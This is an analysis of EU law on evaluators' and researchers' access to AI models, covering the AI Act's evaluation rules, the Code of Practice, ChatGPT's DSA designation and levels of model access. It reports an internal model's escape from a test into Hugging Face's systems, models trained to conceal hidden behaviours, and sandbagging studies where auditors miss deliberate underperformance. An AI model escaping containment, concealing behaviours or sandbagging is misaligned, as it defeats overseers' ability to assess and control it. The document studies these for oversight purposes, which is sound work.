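The Act left the details of evaluations to the Commission, which published draft rules on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern took effect.

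Under the final rules, the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model. Its decision must specify the means of access and the deadline, and it can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot obstruct a test with a slow connection. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could learn which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fix only those.

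Most of this was already in the draft. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the draft covered weights and hosting infrastructure. The table shows the main differences between the final text and PPC Land's description of the draft.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | The Commission may ask for all levels of access that employees have | It may ask for this, and is not limited to it |
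| Logs of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" logging | The developer may have to disable it |
| Selection of experts | Open and transparent selection procedure as the standard route | Call for expressions of interest, with the option of a standing list |
| Experts' contracts with developers | Contracts with the developer concerned in the previous 12 months | Contracts with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months |
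| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the employee standard on the day the draft appeared, arguing that employees' access differs from company to company. It proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead, PPC Land reports. The final rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but they keep the employee standard and make clear that access can go beyond it. The association also wanted developers to be able to contest the terms before complying, but the final rules provide no special procedure for that. A developer can ask for more time or go to the EU courts, but a court action does not in itself suspend the Commission's decision.

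The broader test for contracts could disadvantage the most experienced evaluators. METR has worked with five large developers, and an agreement with one of them might now count against it when the Commission wants to test another's model. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint METR. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel without a call.

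### What has to stay confidential

The articles on information requests and evaluations do not oblige the Commission to publish what it finds, and neither do the procedural rules. Article 78, by contrast, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An appointed expert who relied on this exception to publish would be taking a considerable legal risk.

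Authorities must also delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it, according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. That makes sense for a regulator that has closed a case, but it could be inconvenient in research, where another team may want to check the data years later. If a researcher-access clause were added to the AI Act without its own rules on publication and storage, vetted researchers might count as people "involved in the application" of the Act, and Article 78 would then apply to them too.

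Such a clause could borrow one mechanism from the procedural rules. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the European Commission can require a company to justify its claims of secrecy document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if the interest in disclosure is overriding, after giving the company a week to object. The mechanism is mainly meant to let the company under investigation see the evidence against it, so the public benefits only incidentally. But an authority rules on the redactions, whereas METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

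### What the Code of Practice offers outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document finished in July 2025, comes closer to giving researchers access than the Act does. It sets out how developers can show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, and Meta declined, PPC Land reports.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers the role of outsiders before and after a model's release. As part of their risk assessment, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough but found no qualified evaluators.

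After release, signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the model. This covers:

- the most capable version on the market, judged by the systemic risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, if it has one;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, and its chain of thought.

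The last of these is the most valuable to a researcher. Safety training can make a model refuse a dangerous request it could carry out, and a tester who sees only refusals may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model after removing the safeguards. Signatories can provide the access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. The list does not mention activations or fine-tuning. Models that are as safe as one already assessed are exempt here too.

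The Code also deals with the account suspensions and legal threats that worried researchers in 2024. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a model or publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. A signatory's disclosure procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's veto over METR's August review had no time limit.

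This could make a large difference to someone planning a study, because a search for rare failures can take hundreds of thousands of answers, which a signatory might have to provide free. But the signatory chooses the researchers. It publishes the criteria, assesses the applications and decides how many evaluators are "adequate". The Code provides no authority to which a rejected applicant can appeal.

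The access is meant for monitoring systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. The Code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A study of whether a model can manipulate voters might fit one of these categories, but a study of factual mistakes about polling hours or bias in job advice would be much harder to fit.

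The Code has some legal weight. Article 53 of the AI Act allows developers to rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and a developer that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If a signatory never gave an outside evaluator access, the AI Office could question whether it was managing systemic risk properly. But the Commission fines companies for infringing the Act, and a breach of the Code is not automatically an infringement. The promise of access also does not give an individual evaluator a right to claim it, whereas a researcher can rely on an approved request under Article 40 of the DSA. Companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, have made no such promise.

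The AI Office is considering a deeper kind of outside evaluation. On 27 November 2026 it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, much as METR's team did at Anthropic. The AI Office asks what evaluators should be able to see, and suggests training data, logs of how the company uses its models internally, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks on what grounds a developer might redact a report or delay it, how long a delay could last, and whether the report should say if the redactions affect its conclusions. The answers could shape what the AI Office expects of developers, but the call is only a request for expert opinion and does not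 oblige any developer to admit an evaluator.

### Models that never leave the company

Many of the most important questions about AI risk concern models that the public cannot use. Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A company might also keep its best model in-house permanently to speed up its own research. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models.

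Whether the Act covers models used only inside a company became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". If the Act did not cover that model, the Commission could not evaluate it under Article 92.

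The difficulty is Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. It covers companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Pistillo points out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. This is a good argument that the Act covers a system that a developer's staff use in Europe. It is a weaker argument that the Act covers the model inside that system, and Articles 53, 55 and 92 apply to the model.

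The Act covers the model only if "placing on the market" is read broadly. The Act defines that phrase as making a model available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that lets its engineers use a model to build products for sale is arguably supplying it for use in a commercial activity. The obvious objection is that a company does not normally supply something to the market by giving it to its own staff.

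Recital 97 supports the broad reading, up to a point. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. Models used purely internally are exempt only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. The last condition excludes the most capable models from the exemption. The Commission's general guidance also treats internal processes as covered when they are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A court could still find that the recital stretches the text of Article 2 too far.

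Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, Article 2 has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems specifically developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, though it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A developer could rely on Article 2(6) if its internal model only runs experiments, since the model then looks like a research tool. It could also rely on Article 2(8) if the model is still in testing, since the company has not yet put it into service.

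Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly and concludes that internal use falls under the Act unless the model serves research alone. That reading fits the word "sole". Staff who use a model for experiments may well also use it for customer support software, and the model would then lose the exemption. A dedicated research model, like the one at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, is harder to bring within the Act. An escape from a test does not fit the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions well, even when it leads to an attack on another company's live systems, because the Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose.

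The Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and a formal decision might partly settle whether models in internal use count as "placed on the market". A researcher-access clause could be drafted without waiting for that decision if it expressly included or excluded those models. If the clause referred only to "general-purpose AI models placed on the market", the first researcher to request data on an internal model would have to argue that the model was covered before getting any data.

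### How the Act came to have no researcher clause

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added the rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 listed involving independent experts as one way developers of foundation models could evaluate their models and deal with foreseeable risks. This would not have given researchers a right of access, since the developers would presumably have picked the experts. The final articles are weaker still and mention independent experts only where the Commission appoints them.

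The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to simplify how its rules are put into practice. The amended Act's articles on documentation, information requests and evaluations still give access only to authorities, their experts and companies that build on a model. The lack of a clause on researcher access is weak evidence against proposing one now, because it does not show that the lawmakers considered such access and decided against it.

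### Is access for the state enough?

There is a serious case for leaving things as they are. The Commission can already obtain more than any researcher is likely to get, including the weights and whatever the developer's own staff can use. It can also respond to what it finds by imposing a fine or keeping a model off the market. Each additional group with access is another target for thieves, and stolen weights cannot be recalled. For testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a few vetted experts working for a public authority seem a better choice than several dozen university teams with a duty to publish.

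The argument assumes that the Commission will carry out enough evaluations. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers came into force (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If none of them had to read documentation, handle incident reports or do other work, they could form 14 teams the size of the one METR sent to Anthropic to study mainly one question. Appointed experts would help, but the Commission has to find them, check their independence and supervise them.

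Regulators and researchers also want to know different things, and more staff would not change that. The AI Office needs to decide whether a company has complied or whether a risk calls for action, and it has little reason to keep investigating once it can decide. A researcher may want to know why a safety method fails, whether it fails in the same way at four companies, or whether the test everyone uses measures the right thing. The regulator depends on answers to such questions too, because the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, which somebody has to produce. Cotra's objection to confidential reviews also applies here.

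Outside researchers can also check the regulator. If the AI Office looked into a model and took no action, the public might never learn whether it had found nothing, run the wrong tests or decided that a dispute was not worth the trouble. Politics could influence that last decision. The Commission supervises American companies while it is interested in a global agreement on AI, as Uuk reports, and it may not always want to publicise an awkward finding. This is a reason for outside scrutiny even if the Commission has behaved impeccably so far.

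EU lawmakers have already chosen, in Article 40 of the DSA, to give researchers access to platform data alongside regulators. AI models differ from platforms in one important way, because model weights might help someone build a weapon and user histories cannot. That risk is a good reason to reserve some kinds of access for the state, but not to refuse researchers conversation statistics, output probabilities or the results of a developer's bias tests. A leak of these would be much less dangerous, and other scientists can use the findings.

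## What researchers can request from ChatGPT under the DSA

ChatGPT is the first chatbot that the European Commission has designated under the DSA. From January 2027, Article 40 should therefore give researchers access to some data from a developer of general-purpose models without any new law. How much they can get depends on which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers and whether "data" in Article 40 includes a model's inner workings.

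### The designation of 31 August 2026

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI declared that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the DSA's threshold. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties.

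OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, so Ireland's coordinator will decide on applications. A researcher who applies in the first week of January may wait until the end of April for a decision, even if the coordinator meets its deadline of 80 working days.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Two days later, Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had published a press release but not the decision. Early analyses of what the designation covers therefore had to rely on a few sentences of public explanation.

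*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists court challenges to designations, and on 18 October it listed none by OpenAI. EU law allows two months and ten days from notification to bring such a challenge, so OpenAI had until about mid-November. The EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando, Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat, though Zalando and Amazon have appealed. Amazon also obtained an interim order postponing one of its duties, but the Court of Justice overturned it.

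### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format" (reproduced in EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). ChatGPT fits most of this definition when it searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) explain in *Between search and platform* that it uses outside search providers, summarises what they find and links to the pages. Some publishers keep their sites out of its results, but "in principle" allows for gaps, and Google does not index the whole web either.

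Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading. It describes a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in one answer, and treats this as a way of providing a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had also argued for designation, on the ground that the service's function should be decisive. Mast considers the Commission's classification defensible and expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users.

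The difficult part of the definition is "intermediary service". Mast notes that lawmakers wrote the DSA with services that distribute other people's content in mind, whereas a chatbot also produces its own. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a version of this objection by Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that users request text from a model but do not provide it. Under EU case law, a service can lose its hosting status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' content, and a service that writes the content interferes even more.

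Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users provide both their prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying customers set up and can share. This shows that ChatGPT hosts some user content, but it does not make the model's answers someone else's content. The objection would have been more serious if the Commission had called ChatGPT an online platform, because the DSA defines platforms as a type of hosting service. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

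ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, using what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse would count this as search too, since it meets the same need for information and the model retrieves facts in a way that resembles an index lookup. This argument is less convincing because the DSA counts a person as an active user of a search engine if they submit a query and see indexed information, and a model's weights are not an index of websites. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website, but that comparison does not work for answers based on training alone.

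### The chat function and the model as "related systems"

Stan reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions. But they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service, and that comparison seems to support Stan's reading. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function in its own right.

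Researchers might be able to request OpenAI's data on a system even if it is not part of the search engine. Article 34(1), reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires a designated company to assess risks from "their service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers data to study these risks, and Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes this as data "held by" the designated service. If a risk comes from a related system, a researcher can therefore argue that Article 40(4) covers OpenAI's data on that system.

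This argument is strong for the model when it works as part of the search engine. When ChatGPT searches the web, the model reads the pages, selects what to cite and writes the answer, so it very likely counts as a related algorithmic system. Recital 118 of the AI Act also states that the DSA's risk-management rules apply to models embedded in designated search engines.

The Commission has already treated AI features of other search engines this way. In May 2024 it demanded internal documents and data on Copilot and an image generator in Microsoft's Bing (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Google submitted a special risk assessment for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, before launching them in the EU (MLex, *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*).

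The argument is weaker for the chat function because ChatGPT's search was added to a chatbot, whereas Copilot and AI Overviews were added to search engines. If everything connected to a search function were a related system, designating one feature would always cover the whole product, and there would be little point in defining the service.

But the two functions are hard to separate, because ChatGPT decides whether a question needs a web search. If it answers a question about polling hours from memory and gets it wrong, the failure to search is part of the problem, and a study limited to answers that used search would miss it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, so such a study could exclude more than half of them. But a study of how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis may involve no search, so access to data for it would depend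 entirely on whether the DSA covers the chat function.

Mast suggests a sensible division between the two laws, with the AI Act covering risks from the model itself and the DSA covering the service as people use it. A coordinator who adopted this division would probably accept requests about how the model behaves in ChatGPT but reject requests about what it could do in a laboratory.

### Four sample requests

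The ratings below are based on the wording of the DSA and the delegated regulation, since there is little practice to go on. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference on 16 September 2026 that coordinators had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4).

| Request | Does OpenAI hold the data? | Main obstacle | Strength in law |
|---|---|---|---|
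| Which sources ChatGPT's search found, ranked and cited | Probably, at least in part | Outside search providers may hold some of it | Strong |
| Results of internal tests | Yes | Trade secrets, and the link to the search service | Strong for tests of search, moderate for tests of the model alone |
| Activations | Usually only while the model is running | OpenAI would have to create the records | Weak, unless OpenAI already stores them |
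| Weights | Yes | Security, trade secrets and proportionality | Very weak |

A researcher might request records of which pages ChatGPT's search found for questions about an election, in what order, and which of them it cited. These records concern the search function itself, so the dispute over the chat function does not affect the request. The delegated regulation includes data on content recommendations among its examples, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Article 34 expressly mentions media pluralism, which ChatGPT's choice of sources could affect.

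OpenAI could reply that an outside provider ranked the search results and that it has no records of the ranking. If OpenAI kept a log, it would still know which results it received and which it cited.

The nearest precedent, Microsoft's *DSA Qualified Researcher Program*, is less generous. It offers Bing's search queries with their date, market and frequency, and in some cases the links that people clicked. Microsoft includes only queries that occur at least 50 times, and it omits the search results, reasoning that anyone can see them by entering the same query. Neither rule would suit ChatGPT, because people write long, individual prompts that seldom recur 50 times, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The coordinator would not have to accept such limits, because a company's catalogue does not bind it.

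**Internal test results.** The delegated regulation's list also includes feature tests. If OpenAI compared two ways of showing citations, or measured how often its search gave wrong election dates, a researcher would have a good claim to the results. The European Commission also expects data catalogues to cover data on the risks a company identifies in its annual assessment and its measures against them. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found that Zalando's catalogue includes A/B tests.

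Researchers are less certain to get data from general safety tests run on the model before OpenAI built it into ChatGPT. They would have to show that the data helps explain a risk from the search service or a related system. A test for racial bias in answers could qualify, since the model would presumably show the same bias in its search answers. A test of whether the model can sabotage its developer's research probably would not. OpenAI could also object that the tests reveal trade secrets.

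**Activations.** Whether researchers can request activations depends partly on what counts as "data", which the DSA does not define. Annabell reports that Booking.com and Amazon wanted to limit the term to quantitative raw datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Activations are numbers, so they would fit Booking.com and Amazon's definition, though neither company can have had them in mind. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, a companion law to the DSA, defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", which is broad enough to include activations. *Seeing in the dark*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, also argues for a broad reading of Article 40 that includes data about the system, partly because outsiders cannot know in advance exactly what they need.

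The larger difficulty is that activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, and a developer normally has no reason to keep them. According to Annabell, Meta has argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers. Under the delegated regulation, the fact that data does not exist can be a reason why a company cannot provide it. A researcher could ask OpenAI to reproduce the activations by running the model again, but that would be a request for an experiment, and Article 40 does not clearly give researchers a right to one. If OpenAI already recorded activations for its own safety monitoring, a request for those records would be much stronger.

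**Weights.** A request for weights is better founded than one for activations in one respect, because OpenAI cannot claim that the weights do not exist. However, a court could conclude that the weights are part of the algorithm and that researchers' right to access data does not cover algorithms, since the DSA mentions algorithms separately elsewhere. Article 40(3) lets regulators, but not researchers, demand explanations of algorithmic systems, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to "databases and algorithms".

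Even if the weights count as data, a researcher would have to show that the study needs a copy of the model, and a study of, say, election information rarely would. OpenAI could also point to the danger of theft and the commercial value of the weights, both concerns that Article 40(5) recognises. It would have to offer an alternative, such as test results or records of the model's answers, and a coordinator would very likely accept it. Researchers would still be unable to alter the model or trace its reasoning.

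### What is public when conversations are private?

Article 40(12), which requires no coordinator's approval, covers only data that is "publicly accessible" in a service's interface, such as public posts (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* has the full text). Most of what ChatGPT displays is private conversation, which researchers would have to request under Article 40(4), with strict protection for users' privacy.

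Custom GPTs are the nearest equivalent to public posts. Lorente and Gardhouse note that creators can make custom GPTs visible and searchable for all registered users. A researcher could, for instance, ask for a list of the public ones that give medical advice, along with their descriptions. OpenAI might object that custom GPTs are a platform feature and not part of the designated search engine.

It is less clear whether researchers can request shared conversations. Users can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has it, but ChatGPT does not offer a public directory of these links. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this falls short of "dissemination to the public", the DSA's test for online platforms. Article 40(12) uses a different phrase, "publicly accessible", which a page without a password might satisfy. But many people who send a link to a friend would not expect researchers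 to collect the conversation, which is a good reason to interpret the phrase narrowly.

A bolder reading would include ChatGPT's answers themselves. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) interprets Article 40(12) as allowing researchers to scrape what a platform displays to users in its public interface. Anyone can ask ChatGPT a question, and Microsoft calls Bing's results publicly accessible for the same reason. If this reading is right, researchers could claim permission to put thousands of questions to ChatGPT automatically and record the answers, and OpenAI could not simply suspend their accounts for it.

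One objection is that an answer is not accessible until the model writes it, and then only to the person who asked. Coimisiún na Meán's examples, a content library and an interface for public posts, also suggest material that already exists. The claim is still worth making for ChatGPT's search, where Microsoft's position gives it some support. A company that withholds results under Article 40(4) because they are public can hardly deny that they are public when researchers ask to collect them automatically under Article 40(12).

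### Requests about Copilot and AI Overviews

Researchers have tried to use Article 40 to get data on AI features since the day it was supposed to take effect, 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy organisation, and AI Forensics, which audits algorithms, requested internal data on election misinformation in Microsoft's Bing Chat, now called Copilot. AlgorithmWatch (2024) reported that in earlier research on elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland, a third of the chatbot's answers to election questions contained factual errors. Some gave the wrong election date or invented scandals about candidates. The two groups wanted to find out how common the problem was in real use and whether Microsoft's countermeasures worked.

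The request was meant to help before the European Parliament election that June, but the detailed rules for Article 40(4) did not come into force for another 20 months. The Commission acted much faster under its own powers, giving Microsoft ten days in May 2024 to provide the information it had demanded about Bing.

AlgorithmWatch made a second request in October 2025, in the week the new rules took effect, and sent it to the German coordinator for an initial assessment. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the organisation wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read Google's summary. Without those visits, news publishers lose income. AlgorithmWatch had also seen summaries that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he left office.

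Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this investigation. But Bruns reported more than ten months after the request that coordinators had approved no applications, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. He adds that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, mentions a report that the Irish coordinator had rejected one application.

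In April 2026, Italy's Digital Services Coordinator asked the Commission to assess Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

Both of AlgorithmWatch's requests concern how an AI feature affects users and publishers. Neither covers anything inside the model, so they are easier cases than requests for activations or weights. If coordinators need a year or more for these, an application that also raises new questions about what counts as "data" is unlikely to be decided any faster.

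### Models that this route misses

A chatbot with 40 million monthly users in the EU is outside the DSA's strictest tier, however dangerous its model may be. A company can also leave that tier if the Commission withdraws its designation, as it did with Stripchat. A study under way at the time could then lose its legal basis.

The Commission has indicated that large AI models can fall under the DSA if they are integrated into a service it has already designated, Agence Europe reports. The article distinguishes ChatGPT from Grok, which is built into the social network X. Researchers could use X's designation to study Grok's effects on X, but not to study the same model in another company's software.

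Researchers will find it harder to use the DSA to request data on models sold mainly to businesses. When a bank uses a model to answer its customers, that does not make the developer a search engine provider, and the bank's own service will rarely qualify either. The same applies when OpenAI sells its models through an API. A request about ChatGPT might yield information on a model that business customers also use, but not on what happens in their products. Developers that only publish weights for others to download may have no users of their own to count toward the DSA's threshold.

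Researchers can request almost no data about unreleased models. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If OpenAI tested a new model for ChatGPT's search before launch, a researcher might therefore obtain the test results under Article 40(4). A model that OpenAI used only for its own research, like the one at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, would have no comparable link to the search engine.

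## Choosing between prompts, activations, fine-tuning and weights

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but answering many questions about a model requires running it. A clause on AI models would therefore have to state what researchers may do with a model, from sending it prompts to holding a copy of its weights.

AI researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs, and white-box access as full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between.

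The terms "white-box" and "grey-box" are too loose for a legal text. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a product's logs and standing instructions but not to anything inside the model. A clause that listed the permitted operations would avoid the problem.

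### Prompting a fixed version

Prompts allow a controlled experiment. A researcher can ask about polling hours in German and in Turkish and change nothing else, whereas in records of real conversations the German and Turkish speakers will also differ in what they ask and how they ask it. The model version has to stay fixed, because an update halfway through could look like an effect of the language.

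Researchers need many prompts to detect small differences in error rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of the German questions wrong and 12% of the Turkish ones. A researcher needs about 3,800 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of more queries with the value of deeper access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no answers, to treat two groups unequally to varying degrees. They then trained a second program, a probe, to estimate the gap between the groups from 4 to 100 queries, with or without access to the classifier's internals. With the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01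 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. The classifiers were tiny, so the exact figures will not hold for ChatGPT, but the same reasoning applies to any study that compares error rates.

### Output probabilities

With output probabilities, a researcher can read how likely an answer is instead of counting how often it appears. An answer of *n* tokens has the probability

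P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n,

where each factor is the probability of a token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the answer "7" has a probability of one in 1,000, a single request can show this, in place of the roughly 3,000 attempts that prompting alone would take. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can word the same harmful advice in countless ways. Many APIs also return only the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, which may not include a rare one.

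Probabilities can also help predict failures too rare to find in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

Another use is to check whether a "fixed" version really is fixed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different figures each time, partly because other users' requests share the same hardware. They therefore repeated the request ten times, averaged the figures for each token and compared these averages with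 those from another date:

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

Here *a_i* and *b_i* are the averages for token *i* on the two dates. If *S* is larger than chance would explain, something has changed.

The team tested this method on 290 altered variants of five open models. It scored 0.915 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), while two methods that compare the models' answers scored 0.878 and 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two. The team also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for over four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine on Fireworks' 14 endpoints.

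Only 23% of the endpoints researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Researchers can look for changes in a model without them, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) attempts to do, but probabilities make the check cheap enough to run alongside every study. Developers have some reason to hesitate to provide them, since others have used them to work out a closed model's dimensions and reconstruct one of its layers.

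### Versions with fewer safeguards

Signatories of the Code of Practice already promise outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safety measures, which helps because refusals can hide what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues also list the options of switching off the filters around the model and supplying snapshots from earlier in its training. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) adds the "base model", the model before the developer trains it to act as an assistant, and notes that a developer can offer this through an API without releasing the weights.

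*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that earlier versions of a model can reveal behaviour that later versions hide. It trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or secretly favouring a particular country. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it gave 56 models. Before the concealment training, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. Afterwards they rarely did, and an AI investigator limited to ordinary chat identified the behaviour in only 35.5% of its attempts, even with ten guesses each time. Ordinary safety training may hide less than training designed to conceal, so access to earlier versions of real models could help less.

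Researchers also need time. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough time to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones.

### Fine-tuning

A model without safeguards may still perform below its ability. The researcher may have written poor prompts, or the model's training may have taught it to underperform on tests (sandbagging). Further training can show how much better the model can do.

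*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team, which was not told which two, spent 160 person-hours examining the models using prompts and activations. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With fine-tuning and 80 more hours, it classified two correctly.

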